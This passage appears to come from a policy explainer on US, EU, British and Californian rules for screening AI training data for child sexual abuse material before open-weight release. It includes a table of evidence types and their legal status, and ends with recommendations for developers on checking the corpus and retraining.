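American federal law doesn't require developers to check a corpus before they publish a model. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025, would encourage them to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary guidance on screening training data for CSAM, and developers who followed it would get some protection from liability. That protection would address a reason not to screen, since a developer that finds illegal images has also found evidence that it possessed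 them. But developers could still publish a model without screening its training data.

Besides secure testing by vetted institutions, Kale and colleagues want American regulators to examine what the makers of fine-tuning software do to prevent abuse. A law on base models would miss these makers, whose software offenders use to specialise open models.

Disclosure rules are further along. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned it. The EU's AI Act requires a similar summary for general-purpose models, including open ones, and the European Commission's template covers what the developer did to remove illegal content. A general description can satisfy such rules, so developers may not publish the numbers an outsider would need to judge a clean-up.

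### The evidence a release decision should rest on

A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs evidence about both the training data and the model. The table shows the legal position as of December 2026.

| Evidence | Status |
|---|---|
| A check of every training file against current hotline lists, including data behind reused components | Voluntary. A US bill would encourage it, and the EU names data cleaning as one possible safeguard. |
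| Reports of the CSAM found | Law for American providers that know of it, though the law may not cover groups that only compile datasets. Including source addresses is voluntary. |
| A summary of the training data and how the developer cleaned it | Law in California, and in the EU for general-purpose models. Publishing the number of matches is voluntary. |
| Proof that safeguards work without a filter that users can easily remove | Probably law in the EU for systems within the scope of the ban. Voluntary in Britain and the United States. |
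| Tests with a lawful proxy concept, before and after fine-tuning | Voluntary. |
| Direct tests of whether the model can produce CSAM | Britain's scheme still needs regulations. In the EU it depends on each country's law. Proposed in the United States. |
| A comparison with the most capable open models already available | Voluntary. |

Direct tests show the most about what a model can do, but few developers can get them. The EU's regulation accepts testing for CSAM only where national law provides a defence, and doesn't create one itself. Most developers will have to rely on proxies, which give more convincing evidence that a safeguard is weak than that it is strong enough.

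Developers should check the corpus first, because this provides the only evidence they can obtain on their own, apart from needing access to the lists. A developer who hasn't done this check should not publish the weights. If a hotline confirms a match after release, retraining will cost about as much as it would have before, but the old version will remain in circulation.

If the check finds CSAM, the developer should retrain before releasing the weights, even if the images are too few to affect what the model can do. Concept erasure is not a substitute, because it leaves the influence of the victims' photographs in the weights. If the check finds nothing, the developer can publish the result with the date and the lists it used, so that others know when to repeat the check.

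A developer with a clean corpus still has to weigh the risks of releasing the model's weights. If the model adds little to what existing open models can do, and its safeguards withstand fine-tuning at least as well as theirs, the added risk is probably small and the benefits of openness may outweigh it. If it can do something no open model can, such as making much more convincing video of a real person from a photograph, the developer has good reason to keep it as a hosted service until someone with legal authority has tested it.
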